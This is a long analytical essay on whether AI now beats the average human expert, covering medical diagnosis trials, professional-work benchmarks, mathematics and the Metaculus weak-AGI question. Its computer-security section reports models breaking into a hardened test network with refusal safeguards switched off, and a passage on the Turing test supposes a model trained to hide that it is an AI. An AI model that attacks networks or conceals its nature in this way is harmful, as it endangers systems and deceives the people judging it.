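Consistency is a separate problem, because a model that can answer a question correctly may not do so every time. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right on every attempt. The best score was 92.4%. An error that occurs once in a hundred attempts would barely change a normal benchmark score, but an adviser with thousands of clients would make it regularly.

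### What a fair comparison needs

The people in the comparison should do the task for a living and be working in their own specialty. Margondai and colleagues criticise a 2025 study by Microsoft-affiliated researchers partly for not meeting this standard. In the study, an AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 published medical cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. But the physicians were generalists, the cases were extreme, and the researchers didn't let the physicians use search engines or ask colleagues, as doctors can when they see patients.

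Both sides therefore need the same information and the tools they would normally use. Identical conditions can still favor one side. In a trial that Mollick cites, 20 primary care doctors and a Google model held live text chats with actors playing patients. Text was the model's natural medium but probably a small part of the doctors' usual work.

The result can also depend on the time limit. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison from Stanford's 2025 AI Index of AI agents and human experts on AI research tasks. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Both limits are valid, so a claim of focused intelligence has to state which one applies.

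Graders shouldn't know which answers came from the AI. Martínez points out that in the original bar exam study, the researchers graded GPT-4's essays themselves, knowing whose they were, without an official rubric or training as bar examiners. Independent lawyers who graded blinded samples gave scores at least as high. OpenAI's GDPval, a test based on work from 44 occupations, did better by having experienced professionals grade the work blind. However, agreement between its graders was limited, and blinding is less effective when graders can recognise an AI's style. It is also better for someone other than the developer to run the test, but OpenAI ran GDPval itself.

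Finally, the tasks must be absent from the training data, or the AI may be reproducing memorized answers that the experts have to work out. Margondai and colleagues describe a sign of this on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs. Models could often name the faulty file from the bug description alone, and did so far more often for projects in the benchmark than for other projects.

Keeping the questions private is one defence, which is why Artificial Analysis (2026) gave private tests more weight in its main index in September. Publishing only some of the questions also lets evaluators check for memorisation. Across 86 models, the average net score on AA-Omniscience's public questions was within 0.2 points of the average on its private ones, so there is little sign that publication raised scores.

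The other defence is to use new tasks. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google's Gemini Deep Think worked on that year's problems within the human time limit and scored an officially certified 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. That meets nearly every requirement for a fair comparison, but the human contestants are school students, so the result doesn't compare AI with the average professional mathematician.

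## Fields in which AI has passed the average expert

Medicine has the best evidence, because researchers have repeatedly given an AI and practising doctors the same cases and had other doctors grade both sets of answers blind. Law, writing and consulting have fewer such tests, and several of the results Mollick cited in 2024 compare AI with ordinary people or students. In mathematics and computer security, AI has recently done things that the average expert plainly couldn't, but these results didn't come from direct comparisons with experts.

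### Medical interviews with actors

The medical model in Mollick's essay was Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), which interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. Google trained it partly on simulated consultations with an AI patient, using automated feedback to improve its responses.

The test resembled a practical exam for medical students. Actors played patients from written scenarios, and each scenario took place twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care doctors. The order was random, and the actors didn't know whether they were chatting with AMIE or a doctor. After each chat, AMIE or the doctor submitted a ranked list of possible diagnoses and a plan for the patient. Three specialists then graded the case, also without knowing which had handled it.

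One Useful Thing gave the results of an early version, in which the specialists rated AMIE higher on 28 of 32 measures and the actors rated it higher on 24 of 26. There were 149 scenarios, which the essay mistakenly gives as the number of actors. *Human-Computer Interaction*, a review of research on AI and communication in healthcare, reports that there were 20 actors.

AMIE's lead was slightly larger in the version that *Nature* published in April 2025. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) used 159 scenarios, and AMIE scored higher than the doctors on 30 of the specialists' 32 measures and 25 of the actors'. The specialists found no significant difference in whether the advice to seek more urgent care was appropriate or whether the answers were free of made-up statements. Both affect safety, so a doctor who is average on them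 could still be the safer choice.

AMIE also gave more accurate diagnoses than the doctors, even when only the first diagnosis counted. Part of its lead on the full lists could come from their length, because it offered ten possibilities while the doctors averaged about five. But it did not match the doctors in a group of scenarios in obstetrics, gynaecology and urology.

To find out where AMIE's lead came from, Tu and colleagues then had it diagnose the patients from transcripts of the doctors' chats. An automated grader rated these diagnoses about as accurate as those from AMIE's own interviews, and both sets as more accurate than the doctors'. AMIE was therefore roughly as good as the doctors at getting information from patients and better at interpreting it. By Mollick's definition, this is evidence of focused intelligence at interpreting a medical history, but not at taking one.

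Text chat probably put the doctors at a disadvantage, and a newer study removed that disadvantage by using video calls. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with 15 actors in 100 new scenarios. One part of the system talks to the patient, another plans the questions and tracks possible diagnoses, and a third watches and listens for signs such as a cough. AMIE could also guide a patient through simple physical tests, such as holding out both arms to see whether one drifts.

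Ten primary care doctors held video calls for the same scenarios, and 20 others did the grading. The graders rated AMIE as good as or better than the doctors at taking a history, diagnosis, treatment planning, and observing and examining the patient. The actors preferred AMIE's way of assessing and explaining their condition but preferred the doctors for rapport, even though the doctors had their cameras off. The researchers had asked for this because AMIE had no face to show.

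The video study left out much of a doctor's practice, including children, hospital inpatients, skin complaints and signs an actor can't fake, such as a swollen gland. AMIE had trouble with fine anatomical detail, subtle emotions and fast movements. The ten doctors averaged only four and a half years' experience after training, so they may be a little below the average expert. Even so, the two studies together are good evidence that AI beats the typical primary care doctor at remotely diagnosing patients played by actors.

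### Medical interviews with real patients

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* compared AMIE with primary care doctors in simulated care over three text chats, about two days apart. Treatment plans had to change as new information came in. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) describe AMIE's results in such simulations as comparable to those of doctors, and in some respects better. They then tried it at a primary care clinic in Boston with real patients, who are harder to interview than actors with a script.

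Between April and November 2025, 100 patients with urgent but non-emergency complaints chatted with AMIE up to five days before their appointments. A doctor watched every chat live and could stop it. The patient's own clinician received the transcript, including AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. Eight weeks later, three doctors used the medical records to establish what had been wrong with each patient.

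AMIE had listed the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who also kept their appointments. The correct diagnosis was among the first three on the list for 73 patients and at the top for 55. Graders who didn't know whether a diagnosis or plan came from AMIE or the clinicians found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses, or in how safe and appropriate the plans were. The clinicians' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective.

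This result is weaker evidence of focused intelligence than the simulations. The definition requires AI to beat the average expert, and finding no difference among 98 patients doesn't prove even that the two are equal. The comparison also favoured each side in different ways. The clinicians could examine the patient, which AMIE couldn't, but they could also read AMIE's interview and diagnoses beforehand, so their answers weren't fully independent. No test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, so it may have been only the clinician's best judgement. The clinicians included trainees and nurse practitioners as well as fully qualified doctors.

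*The Lancet* published the study in October 2026, and Schaekermann (2026) announced it for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) points out that the study had no comparison group, took place at one hospital and was funded by Google's parent company. The supervisors never had to stop a chat for safety reasons, but they corrected or added to up to six chats. In one chat, AMIE described a past operation as upcoming.

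Screening also made the cases easier than those on a normal day's list, since each patient had a single main complaint and the researchers excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. On the other hand, this version of AMIE ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which are now well behind the best. The study shows that a supervised AI can interview real patients competently, but not whether it does so better than the average doctor.

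### Diagnosis in the emergency room

Another Boston study used real patients' records, which avoided the need for actors and the problem of doctors seeing the AI's answer. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) gave the records of 79 emergency-room cases to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, and to two experienced hospital doctors. Each listed possible diagnoses at three points in the patient's stay. Two other doctors graded the lists, and more than four times out of five they said they couldn't tell whether a list came from a person or an AI.

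| Exact or very close diagnosis | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| After an emergency doctor's first assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The model o1 had its widest lead when patients arrived, when the records contained the least information. At that stage it was right in 52 cases and the better doctor in 43. By admission, its lead over the same doctor had shrunk to three cases, 63 against 60, which could easily be luck.

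Two doctors are also too few to represent the average expert. If both were a bit weaker than their colleagues, o1 might have beaten them without beating the typical doctor. The task was limited to a second opinion on paper, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency doctors often care less about the exact diagnosis than about who needs treatment first, what to do immediately and where to send the patient next.

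The same paper reports several tests on written cases with larger groups of doctors. On five cases about what to do next for a patient, o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, had a median score of 86%, compared with 34% for doctors using their usual reference sources. On six unpublished diagnostic cases, it scored 97% and doctors scored 74%, but the difference just missed statistical significance. It was not significantly better than doctors at listing the dangerous conditions that a doctor must not overlook.

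"Superhuman" in the paper's title is therefore too strong, at least for the tasks where the doctors were close behind. But focused intelligence is a lower standard, and o1 probably met it in 2024 for suggesting diagnoses from a patient's records. The models of late 2026 are much more capable.

### Microsoft's diagnostic panel

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) has the largest reported lead over doctors. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes a tool that starts with limited information about a case and must ask questions and order tests before it makes a diagnosis.

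DoNews' *顶刊给"AI医生"正名* (2026) explains how it works. One underlying model plays five doctors with different jobs:

- one keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases
- one picks up to three tests per round, preferring those that would separate the candidates
- one argues against the current favourite
- one watches the cost and can veto an expensive test that would add little
- one checks the reasoning for contradictions.

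In one case, a patient had suffered months of falls, weak legs, bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disease and gave a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to a past gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, identified scurvy as a possible cause, and ordered the vitamin C test that confirmed it.

Physicians averaged 20% in the 2025 version of this study, and one objection was that the researchers had not let them use search engines or consult colleagues. *Science* published a version with a better comparison on 22 October 2026. According to Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026), the AI correctly diagnosed 83% of cases, while generalist physicians who could consult reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%.

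Access to references therefore answers part of the objection, and the AI still leads by 47 percentage points. But the doctors were still generalists, and they worked without the specialists they might consult on a difficult case. The 304 cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which picks them because they are unusual. A generalist who suspected something so rare would refer the patient. The average expert at this task is arguably the specialist who receives the referral, or a team of specialists, and the study included neither.

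The AI may also have seen the answers in training, because the cases were published. Brodeur and colleagues tested a different model, o1-preview, on 143 cases from the same journal. It found the diagnosis in 79.8% of those published before its training data ended and 73.5% of those published later. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so memorised answers probably don't explain most of o1-preview's success.

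MAI-DxO has reached focused intelligence if the expert is a general physician and the task is solving a rare case in a simulation. The title of Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) suggests a much larger goal. Microsoft plans to let real patients use the system at an American medical centre, which would better test whether its lead carries over to ordinary patients. Most of them have common diseases, and a system that is good at suspecting rare ones such as scurvy could order many unnecessary tests.

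### Persuasion, emotional advice and business ideas

The other three studies that Mollick cited in 2024 attracted attention because they concern skills people think of as human, but none compares AI with an established expert.

In the persuasion study, people debated either an AI or another person who had to defend an assigned position. One Useful Thing reports that the AI was 87% more likely than an average human to persuade them. This figure is relative, so if an average human persuaded 30 people out of 100, the AI would persuade about 56.

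The result compares AI with average people, not with trial lawyers or professional negotiators, so it can't establish focused intelligence. Mollick's practical test is also awkward to apply here, because skill at defending any assigned position is more useful in an advocate than in an adviser, and could even make an adviser worse.

The study of emotional advice tested reappraisal, which means finding another way to look at an upsetting situation. For example, someone who failed a job interview might see it as practice for the next one. GPT-4 gave better suggestions than 85% of people and beat human advice-givers on effectiveness, novelty and empathy.

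The experts at reappraisal are therapists, who presumably do it better than most people. If skill at the task follows a normal distribution, beating 85% of people puts GPT-4 about 1.04 standard deviations above the public's average. It would then beat the average therapist only if

$$\mu_{\text{therapists}} < \mu_{\text{public}} + 1.04\,\sigma_{\text{public}}.$$

This may well be true, since some therapists are not very good and reappraisal is only part of what they do. But a comparison with the public can't show it, as the bar exam percentiles illustrate.

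The startup study came closer to a professional comparison, since GPT-4's ideas beat those of business students, who know more about the subject than the general public but are not yet experienced founders. The outside judges rated ideas rather than businesses, and it can take years to find out whether an idea was good. Because there is no agreed outcome to check at the time, it is doubtful whether having a good business idea is a clearly defined task in Mollick's sense.

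Another problem with comparing average ideas is that a founder needs only one excellent idea and can throw the rest away. Somebody with one brilliant idea and many mediocre ones may therefore be better off than somebody whose ideas are all decent. AI can produce hundreds of ideas at almost no cost, an advantage that average quality doesn't capture. Somebody still has to recognise the best idea, as the judges did in the study.

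Focused intelligence is plausible in all three areas, particularly now that GPT-4 is so far behind the leading models. In October 2026, Mollick counted 180 models that were better than GPT-4 was at its release, including 19 that can run on a modern smartphone. But better models don't make the average people in the older studies experts, so those studies can't replace the missing comparisons with experts.

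### Law, writing and consulting

OpenAI's GDPval is a broader test of professional work, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task requires a finished piece of work that a professional might hand to a client or manager. People with an average of 14 years' experience in the occupation wrote the tasks.

In the 2025 study, GDPval's blind graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the human expert's in just under half of the comparisons. Margondai and colleagues note that the experts therefore still won the majority. They consider the trend a more legitimate finding than the level of performance, because it roughly tripled between the 2024 and 2025 generations of models.

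Counting a tie as a success makes the score easy to misread. Let $w$, $t$ and $l$ be the shares of comparisons that the AI wins, ties and loses. GDPval's headline number is

$$w + t,$$

but an AI does better than its opponents only if $w > l$. A model that won 35% of comparisons, tied 20% and lost 45% would have a headline score of 55%, and the experts would still be ahead. In the 2025 study there is no such ambiguity, because the score was below one half and the AI must have lost more often than it won.

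GDPval may be a harder test than the definition requires. Fourteen years is a lot of experience, so the people OpenAI recruited may well be better than the average practitioner. A model that narrowly lost to them could still beat a professional picked at random.

The overall score also combines many different tasks. If a model scores just under 50% overall and its performance varies between occupations, it probably wins in some and loses badly in others. Focused intelligence requires success in only one task, so the overall score could hide results that already meet the definition. The scores for single occupations are more relevant, although about 30 tasks per occupation is a small sample.

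The 2025 score should not be taken as a description of AI in late 2026. A measure that had tripled in one generation had very little distance left to cover, and the best models have improved enormously since. It would be surprising if they still lost most of the comparisons. (Claims that AI does such work a hundred times faster and more cheaply are less secure. They count only the cost of running the model and leave out the human time spent specifying the task and checking the result.)

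In law, the most careful comparison is still the bar exam, on which GPT-4's essays fell far short of the average successful candidate's. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, so this result is little evidence about today's models. According to the *Co-Existence* site, AI can now write a brief as good as an expensive attorney's. If independent lawyers agreed in a blind comparison, that ability would count as focused intelligence at the task.

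Writing shows why the task has to be specific. It was on the 2024 list of fields where focused intelligence had probably arrived, yet Mollick still considered AI a bad long-form writer in October 2026. Both could be true, because a press release is short, has a standard form and takes an experienced writer about an hour, while a novel has to stay coherent and interesting for hundreds of pages. An AI could write better press releases than the average copywriter but worse novels than most published novelists.

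GPT-4 never worked alone in the Boston Consulting Group experiment, so the experiment can't show whether AI by itself outperforms the average expert. Informal evidence suggests that AI can now do some of the same work unaided. To make the charts for his October essay, Mollick gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a couple of sentences of suggestions. In minutes, it did research, layouts and citations that he says would have taken him hours. It also corrected a date calculation he had got wrong. However, he still chose between its versions and asked for improvements, and he compared the AI with himself rather than with a professional designer or analyst.

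### Science questions and mathematics

AI passed experts early at answering hard science questions. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. When it came out in late 2023, people with doctoral-level knowledge of the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised themselves, and the best model scored 39%. Margondai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% in December 2024.

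AI's results on GPQA are a clear win over real experts on a well-defined and difficult task. An independent audit found that most questions in the benchmark's hardest subset were valid, so flawed questions don't explain the results. The task itself is of limited importance, though, because nobody pays a chemist to answer exam questions. A good score shows that a model has the knowledge and reasoning for scientific work, but not that it can do the work. Mollick calculates that the cost of AI use per correct GPQA answer has fallen 750-fold, from 30 cents to four hundredths of a cent.

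In mathematics, AI has moved from competition problems to research. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with 28 points out of 42, but they needed experts to translate the problems into a formal language and days of computing to solve them. A year later, Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard without either.

The most striking result came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Its exact statement is about the zeta function, which for suitable values of $s$ is the sum

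$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s}.$$

Mathematicians extend this function to other complex numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of $s$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}$. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI.

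The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so its verification doesn't depend on human graders or their biases. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, used separate computer checks to confirm the proof, a more general result, and a shorter version of 76,000 lines.

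Alpöge guided Claude's approach, and Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The result is therefore partly an example of co-intelligence, with an expert who was probably well above average. It is hard to tell from the outside how much credit each deserves. But the average professional mathematician could not have proved the Riemann hypothesis with any amount of ordinary help, and the best in the world had failed for 167 years.

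A single famous proof also doesn't establish how often AI succeeds, because people announce the problems it solves and rarely list the ones it failed to solve. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier is useful because the set of problems is fixed. Together with the Riemann proof, this score makes focused intelligence in mathematics about as certain as it can be without a direct contest.

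That doesn't extend to everything mathematicians do. One of their most important tasks is choosing which problems are worth solving. Mathematicians had considered Riemann's hypothesis worth proving for a century and a half, so the proof is little evidence of how well an AI would choose.

### Computer security

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests how well AI can break into computer networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed.

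The designers had hardened this network and hadn't planted a way in, so the models couldn't succeed just by finding a deliberate mistake. Both models did original security research during the attack and had no human help, so this is a cleaner test of AI by itself than the Riemann proof. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, probably less than a security consultant charges for a day.

Progress had been very fast. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the harder network.

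The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such requests, which is reasonable in a test of ability. But a setup error also gave the models more initial access than intended, and no defenders were watching the network. A company's security team might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it, and avoiding detection is a large part of a professional attacker's skill.

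The published result has no human baseline either, so nobody knows how many professional testers would have got in or how long they would have needed. It seems likely that the average tester would have failed, because the network was built to resist attack and breaking into it took new research. The case for focused intelligence is therefore strong but indirect for compromising a network that nobody is actively defending. The test did not measure whether the AI could succeed against people trying to stop it.

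## Weak AGI: every task in one job

An AI with focused intelligence may be useless for the rest of the job. Weak AGI is the tier for whole jobs, and an AI reaches it by beating the average expert at all the tasks of a job, for at least one job. If $J$ is the set of tasks in that job and $P_E(t)$ is the average expert's performance on task $t$, the condition is

$$P_M(t) > P_E(t) \quad \text{for every } t \in J.$$

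Weak AGI is the any-task standard applied to a single job. It covers the dull tasks as well as the difficult ones, so an AI tax adviser would also have to send reminders and copy figures between forms. People do such tasks almost perfectly, so matching them should be good enough.

Mollick wrote of "a machine", so one system has to do the whole job. If an employer needs a different AI for each task and a person to transfer work between them, that person is still doing one of the job's tasks.

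### Why "all" is so demanding

Suppose a job has 20 tasks, and an AI has a 95% chance of beating the average expert at each of them, independently of the others. Its chance of winning at all 20 is

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

An AI that is almost certain to beat the expert at one or more of a job's tasks will probably still fall short of weak AGI. It would need a 96.6% chance on each task to have a 50% chance of beating the expert at all of them, and a 99.7% chance on each to have a 95% chance.

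The 36% figure assumes that the tasks are independent. If they all depended on a single skill, the AI would beat humans at all of them or none, and its chance of beating them at all would be 95%. Human abilities tend to go together, but AI abilities are uneven, so 36% is probably the better guide for AI.

The chance of success also depends on the number of tasks. At the same 95% per task, it is 77% for a job with five tasks and 13% for a job with 40. But Mollick requires success only in *some* jobs. Given ten unrelated jobs with a 36% chance each, an AI would have a 99% chance of succeeding in at least one. Real jobs share tasks, such as dealing with clients, so one weakness could rule out many jobs at once. Still, weak AGI is likely to come first in a job with few tasks, perhaps long before AI can do most jobs.

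Most people wouldn't pass this test in their own jobs. Half of all experts are better than the median expert at any given task, so if their skills at 20 tasks were independent, only about one in a million would be better than the median at all 20. The true share must be larger, because a good accountant is usually good at several parts of accounting, but few people beat their typical colleague at everything. Taken literally, the definition of weak AGI therefore requires a system much better than an ordinary employee.

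### Other meanings of "weak"

The philosopher John Searle introduced the term "weak AI" in a 1980 paper, *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, for the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. He accepted this view but rejected strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program really has a mind.

Searle's distinction has nothing to do with how well a machine works. An AI that beat the average tax adviser at every task would be weak AGI even if it understood nothing, and a machine with a mind might be bad at every job. (People also use "weak AI" for any narrow system, such as a spam filter, which adds to the confusion.)

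Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, called GPT-4 a "weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it could do almost any short intellectual task at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager. Here "weak" describes the level of performance across a very wide range of tasks. Mollick's weak AGI, by contrast, has to outperform experts, but only within one job.

### The Metaculus question

Weak AGI is most easily confused with "weakly general AI", a term from the forecasting site Metaculus. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), posted in January 2020, asked forecasters to predict when a single system would pass four tests. A related Metaculus question calls such a system "(weak) AGI", which adds to the confusion.

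The tests, as *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises them, are all supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person:

- passing a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, where judges have to mistake the program for the human and the human for the program
- scoring at least 90% on Winograd questions, which require some knowledge of the world
- reaching the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university admissions exam, from images of the pages
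- exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, using only the picture and the normal controls, with less than the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

A typical Winograd question is: "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big. What is too big?" Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader has to know how objects fit inside each other.

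No job consists of these four tests. An AI could pass them all and still be unable to do any job, particularly because each test is short and many jobs involve projects that last for months. An AI could also do everything a tax adviser does but be unable to get past the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

By early 2026, Mollick thought the game was the only test left to pass. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd questions and GPT-4 with the SAT. There are several objections to this count.

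Most obviously, it combines three models, while the question asks for one. Matuschak quotes the rule that the system must be unified enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or identify objects while it plays the game. The rule is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs. This is a good reason not to resolve the question, but it is weak evidence about ability, since GPT-4.5 could presumably do most of what the two older models could.

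The Winograd result is also doubtful. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 reported at most 89.7% on the original questions and 77.7% on a harder set called WinoGrande, both below the required 90%. GPT-4's SAT result was well above the 75th percentile, but the rules allow fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, and OpenAI hasn't published what GPT-4 trained on. The models of late 2026 will probably meet both requirements if somebody tests them under the right conditions.

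Whether AI has passed the Turing test is harder to settle. According to *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time in March 2025. Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) quotes the writer Deni Ellis Béchard as saying that this "barely made the news". But the conversations lasted only five minutes, the judges were students and online volunteers, and the 73% was for a version of GPT-4.5 instructed to adopt a humanlike persona.

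Metaculus's administrators have interpreted the Loebner standard as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this makes it the hardest of the four, because it is the only one in which somebody is trying to make the AI fail. An experienced judge could ask both contestants how to make a chemical weapon and identify the AI by its polite lecture on safety. A company could train a model not to give itself away, but it has little reason to, and the question requires a system that somebody has actually built.

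Learning an unfamiliar game looks like less of a barrier than it used to. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it even in ARC Prize's standard setup. But those games are turn-based, while *Montezuma's Revenge* requires well-timed jumps. Matuschak thought GPT-4 could probably have passed the other three tests with special training but was much too slow to play in real time.

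The median Metaculus forecast for weak AGI was December 2026 in December 2024, October 2027 in October 2025, and June 2028 in June 2026. The date was two years away each time, even though AI had improved a great deal. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that Mollick pointed out in March that forecasters expected the milestone later than they had before ChatGPT came out.

One explanation is that forecasters have learned how much the outcome depends on the question's detailed criteria and on whether anybody runs the tests. In October 2026 the question was still open, and the median forecast had moved earlier, to 3 September 2027, with the middle half of the forecast running from September 2026 to November 2029. None of these dates is a forecast of weak AGI in Mollick's sense.

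### Who lists a job's tasks

Testing for weak AGI requires a list of the job's tasks, and Mollick didn't say who should write it. Even his examples are unclear, because "some aspects of legal work" are a job only if somebody does nothing else.

The US Department of Labor's O*NET database is an obvious first source for a job's task list. It lists roughly 20 tasks for a typical occupation, and the department does not sell AI. But it describes an occupation across many employers, and a given worker may never do half of the tasks. An employer's job description fits the particular post better, but managers write it to attract applicants and may leave out much of the daily work. An AI company that wrote its own list could omit the tasks its product did badly.

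The result also depends on how finely the list divides the work. "Prepare the client's tax return" could be one task or a dozen. An AI that is worse than the average adviser at one of the dozen steps might still produce better returns overall, so it would pass if the return counted as one task but fail if each step counted separately. It seems sensible to divide the work only where one person could hand it to another and somebody could judge the result.

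Some of the most important work is missing from lists of a job's tasks because everyone assumes a competent person will do it. For example, a client may ask an accountant for help with a transaction that would save a little tax but ruin the business, and a good accountant would notice the mistake. Noticing such mistakes should count as a task, since evaluators can mix bad requests with ordinary ones and compare how many the AI and the experts catch.

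Calming an upset client should count as a task too, though it is harder to score. An AI could be worse than a human at this even if it is better at the technical work. In Google's video study, the actors preferred the doctors for rapport even though AMIE did at least as well at diagnosis.

Taking responsibility is better understood as a condition of holding a job than as a task that an AI does well or badly. An accountant's signature on a set of accounts is valuable partly because clients can sue the accountant and a professional body can take away the accountant's licence. Improving an AI's abilities would not give it a licence that could be taken away. An employer may therefore be unable to give the job to an AI, even if it does the tasks well.

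### Redesigned jobs and physical tasks

An employer can make weak AGI much easier to reach by changing the job. Suppose an insurer's AI settles simple claims better than the average claims handler but is very bad at disputed ones. The insurer sends every disputed claim to a human team and creates a new job for the AI, "routine claims handler". The AI now does every task in its job. If this counted, any company could turn focused intelligence into weak AGI by limiting a job to the tasks its AI already does well.

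A redesigned job should count only if people already make a living from it. The definition requires the AI to beat an average expert, and a job that no person has ever held has no experts to compare the AI with. Handling only routine claims, for example, would count if some people already do that for a living. Excluding every redesigned job would be too strict, since employers have always reorganised work around new tools.

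Physical tasks raise a similar problem. An office manager might do 19 tasks at a computer and also change the printer's toner. Read literally, the definition excludes every AI without a robot body, because it couldn't change the toner. But an employer would still hire a manager who couldn't do that, and have a colleague do it instead. A hospital wouldn't hire a nurse who couldn't touch patients. A reasonable test of whether a physical task should rule out an AI is whether a person who couldn't do the task could still get the job.

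### Strict and practical readings

These cases are difficult because weak AGI can mean two things. On a strict reading, the AI has to beat the average expert at every task in the job. On a practical reading, an employer could give the job to the AI, with nobody checking its work, and do at least as well as with an average expert. Mollick's phrase "all the tasks in their job" favours the strict reading. His remark in One Useful Thing that there was no weak AGI "in the wild" fits the practical reading a little better, because it concerns systems that people use.

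Suppose a company tries out an AI bookkeeper. It is better than the average bookkeeper at 19 of 20 tasks and slightly worse at persuading customers to pay late bills. Every month it prevents $5,000 worth of mistakes and collects $300 less. It fails the strict test, but the company would be foolish to turn it down. Employers accept this kind of trade-off with people all the time. (It works only if the weak task is a minor one. A bottleneck task, on which the value of the other work depends, would be another matter.)

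The readings can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose a different AI beats the average bookkeeper at all 20 listed tasks, including paying invoices accurately. A fraudster posing as a supplier then sends new bank details. The average bookkeeper would phone the supplier to check, but the AI pays at once. Spotting suspicious requests wasn't on the list, so the AI passes the strict test even though the company can't safely leave it alone with the accounts.

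The practical reading is closer to what most people want to know about their jobs, but it is harder to test. If such a fraud attempt comes about once a year, a one-month trial has only an 8% chance of including one. Employers' decisions are not a reliable test either, because a company may replace its staff with an AI that does worse work but is much cheaper, or keep its staff because customers like them. Only a comparison of the quality of the AI's and the human's work, over a long enough period, can show that an AI has reached weak AGI in the practical sense.

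## Occupations that may have reached weak AGI

No occupation has clearly reached weak AGI on the strict reading. On the practical reading, city taxi driving probably has, and some narrow jobs in customer service, translation and programming may be close.

In One Useful Thing, Mollick named customer service, some legal work and some types of coaching as candidates for weak AGI. The table adds three occupations and shows roughly how AI and people divide the work.

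| Occupation | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Answers routine questions | Settle disputes, calm upset customers, make exceptions |
| Legal support | Searches and summarises documents, drafts briefs | Check the drafts, deal with clients and witnesses, take responsibility |
| Coaching | Runs practice conversations, gives feedback | Hold clients to a plan over months |
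| Taxi driving | Drives, chooses the route | Clean and charge the cars, advise or rescue cars that get stuck |
| Translation | Translates ordinary documents | Certify translations, translate literature, check high-stakes texts |
| Routine software development | Writes, tests and fixes code | Decide what to build, settle unclear requirements |

### Customer service

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the best-known case of a firm that gave customer service to AI and then started hiring people again. In its first month, in early 2024, Klarna's AI assistant handled two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. CX Dive reports that it handled 2.3 million chats and resolved them in less than two minutes on average.

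By May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, was less happy with the results. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with "lower quality". A few months earlier, he had said that AI could already do all the jobs people do.

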